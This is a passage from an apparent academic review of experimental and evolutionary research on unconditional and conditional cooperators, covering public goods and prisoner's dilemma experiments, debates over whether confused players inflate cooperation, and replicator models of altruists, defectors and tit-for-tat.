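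With other cut-offs, unconditional cooperators can disappear from the results. Van Klingeren (2022), in *Using player types to understand cooperative behaviour under economic and sociocultural heterogeneity*, adapted the line-fitting method to a game in which four people share a fishing ground, restraint counts as cooperation, and the cooperative limit is 30 units of fishing effort. The method sorted players by the starting height and slope of their lines into free riders, conditional cooperators and a residual group. Someone who always fished exactly 30 units would have a flat line, and small errors would push it into one of these groups more or less at random. So Van Klingeren had to add a separate class for people who stay near or below the limit whatever others do.

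The loosest rule classifies players only by their first-round contribution. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) pools repeated public goods games with 2,938 participants and counts everyone who gave at least 90% of their endowment in the first round as a full contributor. By this rule, 27.6% of participants are full contributors, with the share ranging from 12% in the seven-round games to 43% in the 30-round games. This group also includes conditional cooperators who expect others to be generous and selfish players who hope to profit from later cooperation.

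*Honour, competition and cooperation across 13 societies* defines conditional cooperation as matching what a person expects from their partner in the same round, and unconditional cooperation as exceeding it. So a person can be unconditional in one round and conditional in the next.

The table applies four of these rules to an imaginary player with 50 tokens. The player gives 30 if the others give nothing, and steadily more as the others give more, up to all 50 if they give everything.

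| Rule | What an unconditional cooperator must do | Result for this player |
|---|---|---|
| Thöni and Volk | Give the same amount above zero in every row | Conditional cooperator |
| Houser and Kurzban | Stay at or above half the endowment | Cooperator |
| *Identifying Latent Intentions* | Give at least 90% in the first round | Full contributor only if the player expects the others to average 37.5 or more |
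| *Honour, competition and cooperation* | Give more than expected from the partner | Unconditional, unless the player expects the full 50 |

Only Thöni and Volk's rule comes close to the definition of unconditional cooperators in evolutionary models. But it doesn't specify how much a person must contribute, so their 4% is best read as an upper limit on the share of people who cooperate fully and unconditionally in this kind of game.

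### Samples outside the usual laboratories

Conditional cooperators are common in many countries. In a Russian replication, Herrmann and Thöni (2009) found about the same share of them as Fischbacher and colleagues had found in Switzerland, but a different distribution of the other types.

*Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) covers about 2,590 people in 134 Honduran villages. It infers types from how players responded to their group's earlier contributions. Conditional cooperators made up 48.4%, free riders 8.5% and hump-shaped players 3.1%. The other 40% fell into a mixed class, which must include any unconditional cooperators because they have no class of their own.

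The standard types fitted even fewer people in rural Mozambique. Allen, Karachiwalla and Rakshit (2025) asked community members how much they would contribute to a new public programme, depending on how many others did. In *Are poor people conditionally cooperative?* they report that 57% matched none of the usual definitions, and that the most common patterns in their sample barely appear in earlier research. These results could reflect real differences between populations, or they could reflect the game, which was adapted for the field. Participants based their answers on the number of contributors rather than the average contribution.

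Some of the largest recent comparisons do not measure types. *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse et al., 2026) reports experiments that identified early contributions and conditional cooperation as two ways groups everywhere managed to provide a public solution. In Frankfurt School's *Homo cooperans*, about 69% of participants accepted a personal cost to support a shared goal. That figure counts people who cooperated once, influenced partly by their expectations about others, so it cannot be compared with the 4%.

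### The lattice experiment

Grujić and colleagues inferred types from repeated play of a prisoner's dilemma. They placed 169 volunteers on a virtual 13 by 13 grid whose opposite edges joined, so that everyone had eight neighbours. In each round, a player chose one move, played it against all eight, and then saw what each neighbour had done and earned. The payoffs were T = 10, R = 7 and P = S = 0 cents.

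The same people played all three parts of the experiment. In the first part, they kept the same neighbours for 47 rounds. In the second, the control, the computer reshuffled everyone after each of 60 rounds. In the third, players were moved to new positions and again had fixed neighbours, this time for 58 rounds. Cooperation started above 50% in the first part and settled near 20% after about 25 rounds. It started at 32% in the third part and settled near the same level sooner. In the control, it stayed near 20% throughout.

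Grujić and colleagues first separated the pure cooperators and pure defectors, who made the same move in every round. They then measured how often each remaining player cooperated after seeing zero, one, two or more cooperating neighbours. "Mostly cooperators" cooperated more than two-thirds of the time whatever they had just seen, and "mostly defectors" defected more than two-thirds of the time.

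| Part | Pure cooperators | Mostly cooperators | Conditional cooperators | Mostly defectors | Pure defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 1 | 2 | 125 | 26 | 15 |
| Reshuffled control | 1 | 2 | 92 | 36 | 38 |
| Last part | 6 | 3 | 91 | 36 | 33 |

Pure and mostly cooperators together number 3, 3 and 9 (1.8%, 1.8% and 5.3% of the volunteers). These shares are about as low as under the strategy method, even though unconditional cooperation sacrificed less payoff in the weak dilemma. At least six people changed class during the session, since the count rose from three to nine.

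The conditional cooperators differed somewhat from those in the public goods tables because their next move depended on their own last move as well as on their neighbours'. Grujić and colleagues call them "moody". After cooperating, they were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated, and in the last part of the experiment the chance passed 50% when at least three of the eight had. After defecting, they were unlikely to return to cooperation, and slightly less likely when more neighbours had cooperated. In the control, players who had just cooperated no longer responded positively to cooperating neighbours. This suggests that reciprocity caused the pattern, because players in the control could not reward or punish neighbours who were about to be replaced.

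Grujić and colleagues ran two simulations to test whether the five types were real or whether everyone followed the same moody rule with different luck. In the one-type version, all 169 agents followed probabilities fitted to the whole population. Cooperation ended at 28% in the first part and 22% in the last, close to the levels in the experiment. But the agents' earnings were much more similar than the volunteers', and hardly any agent cooperated or defected nearly all the time, whereas dozens of volunteers had.

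The mixed version contained the five types in the numbers from the table, with the moody rule fitted only to the conditional cooperators. Cooperation levels were almost the same, at 28% and 23%. This version also reproduced the wide spread in people's earnings and in the number of rounds in which they cooperated.

So people did differ in this experiment, but the simulations are less informative about unconditional cooperators. In the last part, 69 players always or mostly defected and only nine were cooperators, so most of the improvement probably came from including the defectors. The agents also never changed type, so the mixed version describes the mixture without explaining why it exists. Grujić and colleagues leave the evolutionary explanation as an open challenge.

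### Equal earnings and equilibrium

Two of these experiments reported similar earnings for all types. Stable coexistence could explain this, since all types must earn the same at a coexistence point, but equal earnings can also arise in other ways. Kurzban and Houser found that cooperators, conditional cooperators and free riders in their public goods experiment earned statistically identical amounts, though it is doubtful that the earnings were equal. They took this result as support for the view that their participants were in a "stable, polymorphic equilibrium", a lasting mix of several types. Grujić and colleagues found similar earnings for all types, especially in the last part of their experiment, and suggested that their mixture could be evolutionarily stable.

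Within a single public goods group, cooperators always earn less than free riders. All members receive the same return from the pot, so members who contribute less earn more. In Houser and Kurzban's game, a free rider earns one cent more than a groupmate for every extra token the groupmate contributes. Cooperators can match free riders' earnings on average only if they end up in groups with larger pots.

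Houser and Kurzban report average earnings and final contributions for each type over the first seven games. A player's earnings equal 50 minus half of their own contribution plus half of what their three partners gave, so readers can calculate the partners' contributions from these figures.

| Type | Players | Earnings per game (cents) | Own final contribution (tokens) | Three partners' total (tokens) |
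|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free riders | 17 | 76.5 | 7.3 | 60 |
| Conditional cooperators | 53 | 71.7 | 24.5 | 68 |
| Cooperators | 11 | 70.4 | 36.7 | 78 |

Cooperators' partners gave 17 tokens more than free riders' partners. Groups were formed at random, so apart from luck, this difference must come from partners responding to what they saw. A cooperator gave 29 tokens more than a free rider, which cost about 15 cents after the cooperator's own share of the return. Partners' reciprocity made up about 9 cents of this, or roughly three-fifths, so cooperators earned about 6 cents less than free riders.

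If every game counts as an independent observation, the free riders' 6-cent advantage has a standard error of about 3.2 cents and a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 12 cents. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each person appears in seven games. The earnings are therefore statistically indistinguishable in the sense that 11 cooperators are too few to show whether they differ.

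Selection could act on a difference that such an experiment cannot detect. A difference of six cents is 8% of a free rider's earnings. If earnings determined the number of offspring, the ratio of cooperators to free riders would halve in eight or nine generations.

The lattice experiment has the same problem with even fewer cooperators, nine against 69 defectors. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in earnings between the two groups only if the true gap were about one standard deviation of individual earnings.

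On the lattice, neighbouring players face different sets of partners, unlike players in a single public goods group. A defector earns 10 cents from each cooperating neighbour and a cooperator earns 7, so a cooperator needs 43% more cooperating neighbours to earn as much. When 20% of moves are cooperative, a player has 1.6 cooperating neighbours on average, which earns a defector 16 cents a round and a cooperator 11.

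In the last part, the nine cooperators had on average 1.33 other pure or mostly cooperators among their eight neighbours, against 0.39 if the types had been scattered at random. If the nine always cooperated and everyone else did so in 15% of rounds, each of the nine would have had about 2.3 cooperating neighbours on average, just enough to earn as much as a defector in an average position. With random scattering, they would have earned about a third less. The clustering could have been luck, or people may have kept cooperating because a neighbour did. Responses from conditional cooperators may also have helped, since the types also earned similar amounts in the mixed simulation. In the first part, none of the three cooperators had another cooperator as a neighbour, and defectors earned slightly more. Grujić and colleagues attribute the defectors' advantage to the longer period of high cooperation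 at the start.

Even exactly equal earnings would not show that the mix of types is stable, because types also earn the same at an unstable coexistence point and under neutral drift. Only at a stable point would cooperators earn more than the others after a small fall in their share.

Houser and Kurzban's data allow a rough check. They scored each group by counting 0 points for a free rider, 1 for a conditional cooperator and 2 for a cooperator, and found that a group's final contribution rose by about 21 tokens per point. Replacing a free rider with a cooperator therefore adds about 42 tokens, or 21 cents for each member. But the cooperator gives 29 tokens more than the free rider did, so ends up about 8 cents worse off. The three partners together give the other 13 tokens, about 4 each, so each ends up about 17 cents better off. The fitted relation is a straight line, so this loss to the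 cooperator is the same in every group. A stable equilibrium requires cooperators to do relatively better where they are rare, but the data could hardly have revealed such a pattern, because only three groups scored as low as 1 and only two scored as high as 7.

The size of the gap also depends on payoffs that the experimenters chose. If everyone had contributed the same amounts but each token had returned 0.4 cents to every member, as in the game of Fischbacher and colleagues, instead of 0.5, cooperators would have earned 11 cents less than free riders. The two types would have earned the same at a return of about 0.63 cents, which corresponds to dilemma ratios of 0.25. People would change their contributions if the return changed. Still, a fixed mix of types is unlikely to produce equal earnings in dilemmas of every strength, so equal earnings in one laboratory game are weak evidence about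 the situations in which people acquired their types.

Equal earnings do not establish equal reproductive success either. *Games people play* (2005), The Economist's report on the study, called it "a long stretch" from equal success in a laboratory game to equal success in the mating game. If types spread by learning, earnings may be a better guide, but only if people copy those who earn more, and the students had already formed their habits before the experiment. It measured what each type earned in about 90 minutes, in a group whose mix of types depended on who was recruited.

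A better test would put the same people into groups with deliberately different shares of cooperators and compare earnings. According to The Economist, Kurzban and Houser later set up games with players whose types they already knew, to check whether people kept to their strategies and whether a group's contributions were predictable. The same design could show whether cooperators earn relatively more when they are scarce.

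## Whether unconditional cooperators are a stable type or confused players

The replicator equation assumes that a player who cooperates unconditionally today will keep doing so in later games, but most experiments on behavioural types classified people only once. A stable unconditional cooperator would plan a high contribution whatever the others give, and would make the same plan after meeting defectors, in a different game, and months later. They would also have to know that cooperating costs them money, because otherwise they may stop as soon as they work out the payoffs.

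Houser and Kurzban tested the first part of this, which they call the persistence-of-type hypothesis. They classified their students on the first seven games, then looked at the extra games that most of them played. The 35 conditional cooperators who continued followed statistically the same rule as before. All 11 cooperators continued and still gave more than their groupmates, but their rule shifted significantly towards conditional cooperation. Free riders moved in the same direction. Some of this movement is probably an artefact, because people classified as extreme partly by luck will usually look less extreme in the next few games.

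### Ten periods of complete plans

Andreozzi, Ploner and Saral (2020), in *The stability of conditional cooperation*, had 134 people in Trento play a sequential prisoner's dilemma for ten periods, with partners changing at random after each period. Each player had 100 tokens and could transfer 0, 50 or 100 of them to a partner, who received three times that amount. If the only moves considered are full transfer and no transfer, both dilemma ratios are 0.5. In every period, each player stated a first move and a reply to each of the partner's possible first moves, and the computer then assigned the roles.

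In the first period, 67% of players had a conditionally cooperative plan and 21.6% planned to transfer nothing, regardless of what their partner did. Only 26% kept the same plan for all ten periods. Andreozzi and colleagues called a player stable if their class in the first period was also their most common class in the last five.

| Plan in the first period | Players | Stable |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer nothing | 35 | 27 (77%) |
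| Match the first mover exactly | 54 | 16 (30%) |
| Transfer more when the first mover does, without exact matching | 33 | 16 (48%) |
| Hump-shaped | 10 | 3 (30%) |

The 35 defectors here are 26% of the sample, somewhat more than the 21.6% in the article's text. The 30% for exact matchers understates how stable conditional cooperation was, because it counts players who moved from exact to approximate matching as unstable. But many conditional cooperators did become defectors, and almost no defectors became conditional cooperators.

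The article did not put unconditional cooperators in a separate class. Its counts leave between two and about five of the 134 players for all the remaining patterns, so at most about five can have initially planned a full transfer after every move.

In Andreozzi and colleagues' experiment, a player's odds of having a conditional plan fell by about 21% per period. The odds still fell by about 16% per period when the researchers controlled for players' beliefs about their partners' choices, which they measured by paying players for accurate guesses in each period. The usual explanation for falling cooperation is that conditional cooperators become pessimistic about others, but pessimism should change their moves and not their plans. Someone who plans to match the first mover has already decided what to do if the partner defects, so expecting more defection is no reason to change the plan.

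Conditional cooperators might also have given up conditional cooperation because they discovered how many partners would exploit them. To check this, Andreozzi and colleagues showed 66 of the players their partner's full plan whenever those players had moved first. Conditional plans declined no faster in this group, so the researchers think it more likely that players were learning that defection pays. They do not rule out a third explanation, that some players cooperated early on because, with only about 22 people in each session, they might meet the same people again.

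### Other games and later months

Andreozzi and colleagues point out that two older studies, which seemed to show that people keep their types, mainly found that the distribution of types was stable. Muller and colleagues (2008) collected plans in five successive periods and found that the share of each type hardly changed, yet almost two-thirds of participants changed type. Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012) tested people three times over five months and also found steady shares, but nearly half of the participants changed type at least once.

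Steady shares are therefore poor evidence of lasting types, especially when the type is rare. Suppose that between each test and the next, 1% of other players become unconditional cooperators and a quarter of the existing ones stop. Their share will settle just below 4%, close to the figure in Thöni and Volk's pooled data, although hardly anyone remains an unconditional cooperator for long. In an evolutionary model, such switching would act as mutation and could maintain a few unconditional cooperators even if selection worked against them.

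Evidence from different games also suggests that conditional cooperators are a more stable type than unconditional cooperators. Eichenseer and Moser found that mostly different people cooperated unconditionally in each of their two games. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* cites their work as evidence that conditional cooperation carries over between games, while other types depend more on the setting.

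Even conditional cooperation depends on the payoffs. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation*, participants played eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Few second movers were conditional cooperators in all eight, and most changed strategy between games. They cooperated conditionally more often when they gained less by defecting and when defecting cost the first mover more. A model that gives each player one fixed rule regardless of the payoffs omits this variation.

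Some people have no steady rule even within one game. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* groups players by the shape of their contributions over time, then estimates when each player switched between a cooperative and a selfish intention. It classes 21.4% of participants as "Switchers", who repeatedly switched between the two. Of the earlier studies of repeated play it lists, one found 6% altruists and another found 4.7% unconditional high contributors. Both groups are smaller than the 16% to 32% of participants whom such studies typically could not classify.

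### Twenty days of the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) ran the longest test of persistence in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They recruited 113 people online, and 94 completed the experiment. On each of 20 consecutive weekdays, participants played up to 20 games of ten rounds, with a new random partner for each game. Those who finished made about 3,720 decisions each. The payoffs were T = 7, R = 5, P = 3 and S = 1, so both dilemma ratios were 1.

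In a game of known length, a selfish player has a reason to defect in the last round. If both players expect that, each has a reason to defect in the round before, and so on back to the start. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, players did begin to defect earlier and earlier during the first week, but this stopped after about day 7. Of the 94 players, 58 had settled into cooperating until some late round and then defecting. The other 36 (38%), whom Mao and colleagues call resilient cooperators, did not defect first in at least 80% of their games from day 7 on.

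Resilient cooperators are conditional cooperators. They cooperated until their partner defected and then defected for the rest of the game, whereas an unconditional cooperator would have kept cooperating. Mao and colleagues coded play that fitted none of their strategies as "other", and by day 7 this was less than 1% of the total. Their method smoothed over roughly ten games, so it could have missed players who occasionally forgave a defection, but few players could have done so every time.

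To see how the 36 resilient cooperators affected everyone else, Mao and colleagues simulated selfish agents who learn from their past opponents. Without resilient cooperators, defection began earlier and earlier, until it reached the first round. When resilient cooperators made up 40% of the population, the selfish agents cooperated until about round 8, as the real players did, and continued to do so for at least 4,000 games. The shift between these two outcomes occurred when the share of resilient cooperators was roughly 10%.

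A short calculation gives the same threshold. Suppose that all the selfish players defect from the first round, and one of them considers cooperating until the last round unless the partner defects first. Against another selfish player, this loses P − S once. Against a resilient cooperator, it gains R − P in each of nine rounds. If resilient cooperators have share z, the change pays when

9z(R − P) > (1 − z)(P − S)

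If ρ is the risk ratio, this means z > ρ/(9 + ρ). The threshold is 10% when ρ is 1, as in the experiment, and a third when ρ is 4.5. So a minority of conditional cooperators can keep selfish players cooperating even in a fairly strong dilemma, if the games are long enough.

Replacing the resilient cooperators with unconditional cooperators would encourage selfish players to defect. A selfish player would earn 70 by defecting on an unconditional cooperator in all ten rounds, compared with 52 by waiting until the last round to defect. Selfish players keep cooperating with resilient cooperators because resilient cooperators are ready to retaliate.

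The resilient cooperators earned about as much as the others on the first day and significantly less on every day after that. Houser and Kurzban's cooperators also earned less than the free riders, although the gap could have been due to chance. In a public goods game, a consistent contributor's gain or loss depends on how strongly the others respond. If each token returns m to every member, giving one more token costs 1 − m, so it raises the contributor's earnings only if the others together add more than (1 − m)/m tokens in response. This threshold is one token at the return of 0.5 in Houser and Kurzban's game, where partners added about 0.6 tokens, and 1.5 tokens at the more common return of 0.4.

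### Cooperation with computers

Maxwell Burton-Chellew, a biologist at the University of Lausanne, and his colleagues doubt that people's contribution plans in public goods games reveal social preferences. In *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016), Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had people play with computers, so contributing could not help another person. The participants divided into the same types as in games with people. Those who misunderstood how to maximise their income tended to cooperate more, and passing the usual control questions did not guarantee understanding.

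That study and an earlier one like it had only 72 and 40 participants, and compared them with people in other experiments. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports a much larger test, in which 845 people in Lausanne completed the contribution table twice, once for a group with three other people and once for a group with three computers. The payoffs were those of Fischbacher and colleagues. Participants were told that the computers would contribute at random and that only their own earnings were at stake. Before the computer game, they had to click a button to confirm they understood that they were in a group "with the computer only".

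| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 638 (76%) | 580 (69%) |
| Free riders | 84 (10%) | 140 (17%) |
| Other patterns | 123 (15%) | 125 (15%) |
| Average contribution, out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Someone who cooperates out of fairness and understands the game should cooperate conditionally with people and contribute nothing when playing with computers. Only 61 participants (7%) did this, while 550 (65%) cooperated conditionally with both.

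Unconditional cooperators are among the "other patterns", and the results limit how many of them could have been clear-headed altruists, who would give generously to people in every row and nothing to computers. Of the 140 participants who gave computers nothing, 73 also gave people nothing and 61 were the conditional cooperators just mentioned. The remaining six, 0.7% of the sample, may include people with hump-shaped or irregular tables. If 4% of the 845 participants were unconditional cooperators, as in Thöni and Volk's data, there were about 34 of them, and most must have given money to computers.

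People may give to computers because a habit of cooperating, formed in ordinary life, carries over to a setting where it makes no sense, and not because they misread the payoffs. The Lausanne researchers accept this possibility, but answer that people could be misapplying the same habit in one-shot games with strangers, in which case those games would not measure preferences either. For an evolutionary model, the difference between habit and confusion matters more than the motive does, because habitual cooperators can be a lasting type even if they misapply the habit in the laboratory, whereas confusion should fade with experience.

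Burton-Chellew's group has also studied why contributions fall in repeated games. Players normally see both what others gave and what they earned, so the decline could come from disappointed conditional cooperators or from confused players who are learning. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 people and concluded that learning mattered more. Burton-Chellew and West, in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, reached a similar conclusion from 237 public goods games.

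### Replies and counter-replies

If confusion produces the types, explaining the game better should change them. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports an experiment in which some participants read exactly which choice would maximise their own income and which would maximise the group's. The explanation had no statistically significant effect on their plans or contributions. The average first contribution fell by 1.2 tokens, but with 93 participants the experiment could reliably detect only falls of about 3.8 tokens or more.

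Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, trained participants more thoroughly and then compared how they played with people and with computers. The distribution of types differed significantly between the two conditions, and participants contributed more when playing with people. The researchers conclude that social preferences are crucial when people play with people, and suggest that social norms may explain why participants also contributed when playing with computers.

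Researchers then disagreed about how to measure understanding. After the training, only 2.5% of participants in one of Wang and colleagues' experiments and 4% in the other failed a question about how much to contribute to earn the most when the others' total contribution was given. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that 74% of those in the second experiment failed Burton-Chellew and colleagues' question about whether the contribution that earns a player the most depends on what the others give. The correct answer is that it does not, and Strømland and colleagues argue that anyone who understands the game should get both questions right. They also cite a study of 2,042 people in which about 40% failed a question like Wang and colleagues'.

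*Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior* (Fosgaard and Wengström, 2024) objects that Wang and colleagues could not show that the training had reduced confusion, because they had no comparison group with ordinary instructions. Participants also still gave substantial amounts to computers. Wang and colleagues answered both letters, arguing in their reply to Strømland and colleagues that experimenters should minimise confusion rather than use it to explain cooperation. In January 2026, *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* still described the question as unresolved.

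Neither side's comprehension questions detect false unconditional cooperators well. A person who wrongly believes that the best contribution depends on what others give will probably fill in a rising table and look like a conditional cooperator. A confused player would look like an unconditional cooperator only if they believed that giving everything always earned them the most, perhaps because they mistook the group's interest for their own. Fosgaard and Wengström describe a six-item test that covers both the individual's best choice and the group's, and finds errors about each. Giving this test to the few people with high, flat tables would show how many of them know that they are giving up earnings.

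### Which types the models can rely on

Conditional cooperators are the best-supported type, though confusion probably inflates their share in one-shot experiments. Confusion is a poor explanation for Mao and colleagues' resilient cooperators, who had hundreds of games to learn that defecting late paid more. In a survey afterwards, 33 of the 36 said they had deliberately cooperated for as long as their partner did.

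Defectors were the most stable class in Andreozzi and colleagues' experiment, where partners changed every period. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, where the same partners met for ten rounds, only one player defected throughout. Most of the others who stopped cooperating did so near the end, which fits a selfish agent better than a fixed defector.

The case for unconditional cooperators as a stable type is much weaker. They are rare in every experiment that asks players for complete plans, and people who cooperate unconditionally in one game seldom do so in another. In the Lausanne data, almost none of them stop giving when nobody benefits. None of these experiments shows anyone knowingly giving everything through repeated exploitation and still doing so months later. A model with a small, changing group of unconditional cooperators that other types keep replenishing would therefore fit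 the evidence about as well as one with a permanent 4%.

This matters for models such as *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*, in which unconditional cooperators coexist with hump-shaped players. In simulated groups of 12, where the public good appears only once contributions pass a fairly sharp threshold, about 56% of players become hump-shaped and 23% become unconditional cooperators. A group of hump-shaped players always stops short of the threshold, but adding one unconditional cooperator is enough to reach it. That player can then gain more from the public good than they contribute. The mechanism could work in a task like a group hunt, but the laboratory evidence for its two types is thin. Hump-shaped players make up about 10% of participants in standard experiments, and only three of the ten hump-shaped players in Andreozzi and colleagues' sample were stable over ten periods.

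## Reciprocity in repeated games

When the same partners meet repeatedly, a conditional cooperator can treat cooperators better than defectors. The argument that altruists die out assumes that both are treated equally, so it no longer applies. In *The Good, the Bad and the Discriminator* (2005), Brandt and Sigmund analyse the simplest case, a population of altruists, defectors and tit-for-tat players.

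### Drift and the invasion threshold

If each round of a repeated donation game is followed by another with probability w, the game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. The table gives the row player's average payoff per round.

| | Against an altruist | Against a defector | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | b − c | −c | b − c |
| **Defector** | b | 0 | b(1 − w) |
| **Tit-for-tat** | b − c | −c(1 − w) | b − c |

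A defector exploits tit-for-tat only in the first round, so b is multiplied by 1 − w. With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, games last ten rounds on average. A defector earns 3 per round from an altruist but an average of only 0.3 per round from a tit-for-tat player.

Without defectors, altruists and tit-for-tat players all earn b − c, so their shares drift. Let z be the share of tit-for-tat players and 1 − z the share of altruists. A rare defector earns

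(1 − z)b + z·b(1 − w) = b(1 − wz)

This is more than b − c when

z < c/(bw)

With the numbers above, the threshold is 37%. Altruists can therefore drift up to 63% of the population before defectors can invade.

For any prisoner's dilemma with temptation ratio τ, the same steps give a threshold of τ/[w(1 + τ)]. The threshold does not depend on the risk ratio, because hardly anyone loses to defectors while they are rare. If τ is 4.5 and w is still 0.9, the threshold rises to 91%, and defectors can invade once altruists exceed 9%. With the same w, if τ is above 9, defectors can invade even a population of only tit-for-tat players.

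Defectors who invade do not necessarily take over. As they multiply they use up the altruists, and then they mostly meet tit-for-tat players and one another. Brandt and Sigmund show that the share of tit-for-tat grows whenever defectors are present and

z > (1 − w)c/[w(b − c)]

which is 5.6% in the example. Suppose a few defectors enter a population of 80% altruists and 20% tit-for-tat players. By Brandt and Sigmund's equations, defectors rise to about 30% and then disappear, leaving 31% altruists and 69% tit-for-tat players. The failed invasion has moved the population well away from the danger zone. If the defectors arrive when tit-for-tat is below 5.6%, they take over for good.

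Frequent invasions therefore protect cooperation. If they are rare, tit-for-tat can drift below the lower threshold before the next one. That threshold also rises with the strength of the dilemma, to 50% when both ratios are 4.5. Altruists can persist for a long time in this model, but their share does not tend to return to any particular value.

### Mistakes

Drift requires altruists and tit-for-tat players to earn exactly the same, but even occasional mistakes make their payoffs differ. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, and they take turns defecting until another mistake or the end of the game. Altruists do not retaliate, so a pair that includes one soon returns to full cooperation.

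Brandt and Sigmund calculate the effect with a payoff formula that Nowak and Sigmund had published in 1990. If 1% of attempts to cooperate fail, and b, c and w are as before, the payoffs per round are:

| | Against an altruist | Against a defector | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruist** | 1.98 | −0.99 | 1.95 |
| **Defector** | 2.97 | 0 | 0.30 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1.99 | −0.10 | 1.82 |

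Among tit-for-tat players, an altruist earns 1.95 and the tit-for-tat players earn 1.82. Among altruists, a tit-for-tat player earns slightly more than the altruists do, because it saves the cost of cooperating after a partner's accidental defection. Without defectors, the population would settle at 94% altruists and 6% tit-for-tat players.

Defectors can invade that mix, however, and all three types then cycle. Altruists replace tit-for-tat players, defectors exploit the altruists, and tit-for-tat players recover once few altruists are left to exploit. The cycles are closed loops around a coexistence point with 57% altruists, 5% defectors and 37% tit-for-tat players. A loop's size depends on the starting mix, but the average shares over any loop equal those at the coexistence point. Altruists therefore average 57% whenever the population starts with all three types and more than about 6%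 tit-for-tat players. Brandt and Sigmund warn that random shocks can widen the loops until the population reaches a mix from which defectors take over.

In a stronger dilemma, with both ratios at 4.5, the altruists' average drops to 7.5%, and cycles occur only if tit-for-tat starts above 55%. Once the ratios exceed about 8.2, there is no coexistence point.

Altruists also become less common as games get longer. Their average share falls from 57% in games of ten rounds to 33% in games of 100 and 6% in games of 1,000. In this version, players sometimes defect by accident but never cooperate by accident, so two tit-for-tat players eventually become stuck in mutual defection. In an endless game, tit-for-tat players earn nothing from one another, and altruists die out.

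Baek, Yi and Jeong (2017), in *Duality between cooperation and defection in the presence of tit-for-tat*, also study infinitely repeated games, but they make accidental cooperation as likely as accidental defection. Mistakes can then restore cooperation as well as destroy it, and two tit-for-tat players earn half the full reward on average. Altruists and defectors have equal shares at the coexistence point, each close to (1 − c/b)/2. Each share is 33% with b = 3, c = 1 and a 1% error rate, and 8% with both dilemma ratios at 4.5.

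Without mutation, the population again circles this point indefinitely. Baek and colleagues found that a little mutation makes the point stable. With a mutation rate of one in 10,000, every starting mix they tried led to it as long as the cost was below about 80% of the benefit, which corresponds to dilemma ratios below 4. At higher costs, some starting mixes led to defection. Mutation barely moves the point unless the cost of cooperation is extremely low, so recent mutants make up only a small share of the altruists in this model. The exact equality between altruists and defectors is specific to the replicator equation, though, and Baek and colleagues did not find it in a finite population.

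### A cost for conditional play

Tit-for-tat players have to watch their partners and remember what they did. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, modelled altruists, defectors and tit-for-tat players in finite populations, and charged tit-for-tat a small cost for this effort. If the cost is v per round, Brandt and Sigmund place the coexistence point at

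- tit-for-tat: c/(bw)
- defectors: v/(cw)
- altruists: the remainder

With v = 0.01 and the usual values, the equilibrium mix is 37% tit-for-tat players, 1% defectors and 62% altruists. This is close to the mix that mistakes produce, but here the equilibrium is unstable. In a very large population without mutation, the shares spiral away from it until defectors take over.

As tit-for-tat becomes rare, the handicap from mistakes shrinks, because mistakes mainly hurt tit-for-tat players when they meet one another, but the handicap from monitoring other players stays the same. Without defectors to punish, tit-for-tat players therefore decline towards zero, leaving the altruists unprotected.

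Mutation can stop defectors from taking over. *Limit Cycles Sparked by Mutation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Toupo, Rand and Strogatz, 2015) uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which gives a temptation ratio of 1 and a risk ratio of 0.5. For some combinations of the mutation rate and the cost of playing tit-for-tat, the shares of altruists, defectors and tit-for-tat players rise and fall in a cycle that the population returns to after a disturbance. One-way mutation between any two types is enough, even if it only turns altruists into defectors. Altruists can recover without a direct supply of mutants because they out-earn tit-for-tat players whenever defectors are scarce. But the population doesn't always cycle. When tit-for-tat players mutate into altruists, for example, a population that starts with too many defectors still ends up with only defectors.

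Imhof and colleagues found that finite populations can cycle from defectors to tit-for-tat to unconditional cooperators and back to defectors. The population can spend nearly all its time at the tit-for-tat stage, even though defection is the only strict Nash equilibrium, the one state in which any player who deviates does worse. According to Brandt and Sigmund, this happens if the population is large, games are long and mutation is rare.

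The size of the advantage at each stage helps to explain why altruists are in the majority for so little of the time. An altruist among tit-for-tat players has only a slightly higher payoff, because it doesn't have to track its partners' moves, so chance eliminates most altruist mutants before they spread. A defector among altruists spreads quickly because it keeps everything they give up by cooperating in every round. Altruists are therefore rare at most times, although the population repeatedly passes through a stage in which they are the majority.

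These results also depend on how mutation works. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, dropped the usual assumption that every type is equally likely to mutate into every other, and cooperation declined. But Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) report that mutation can raise cooperation in repeated games. Similar cycles occur when players inherit preferences instead of fixed rules, as in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025).

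*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) describes simple evolutionary processes that lead to the highest possible payoff in every repeated dilemma studied, though it notes that cooperation is never fully stable. But a high level of cooperation is not evidence that altruists are common, because when nobody makes mistakes, a population of tit-for-tat players earns exactly as much as a population of altruists.

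### Moody conditional cooperators

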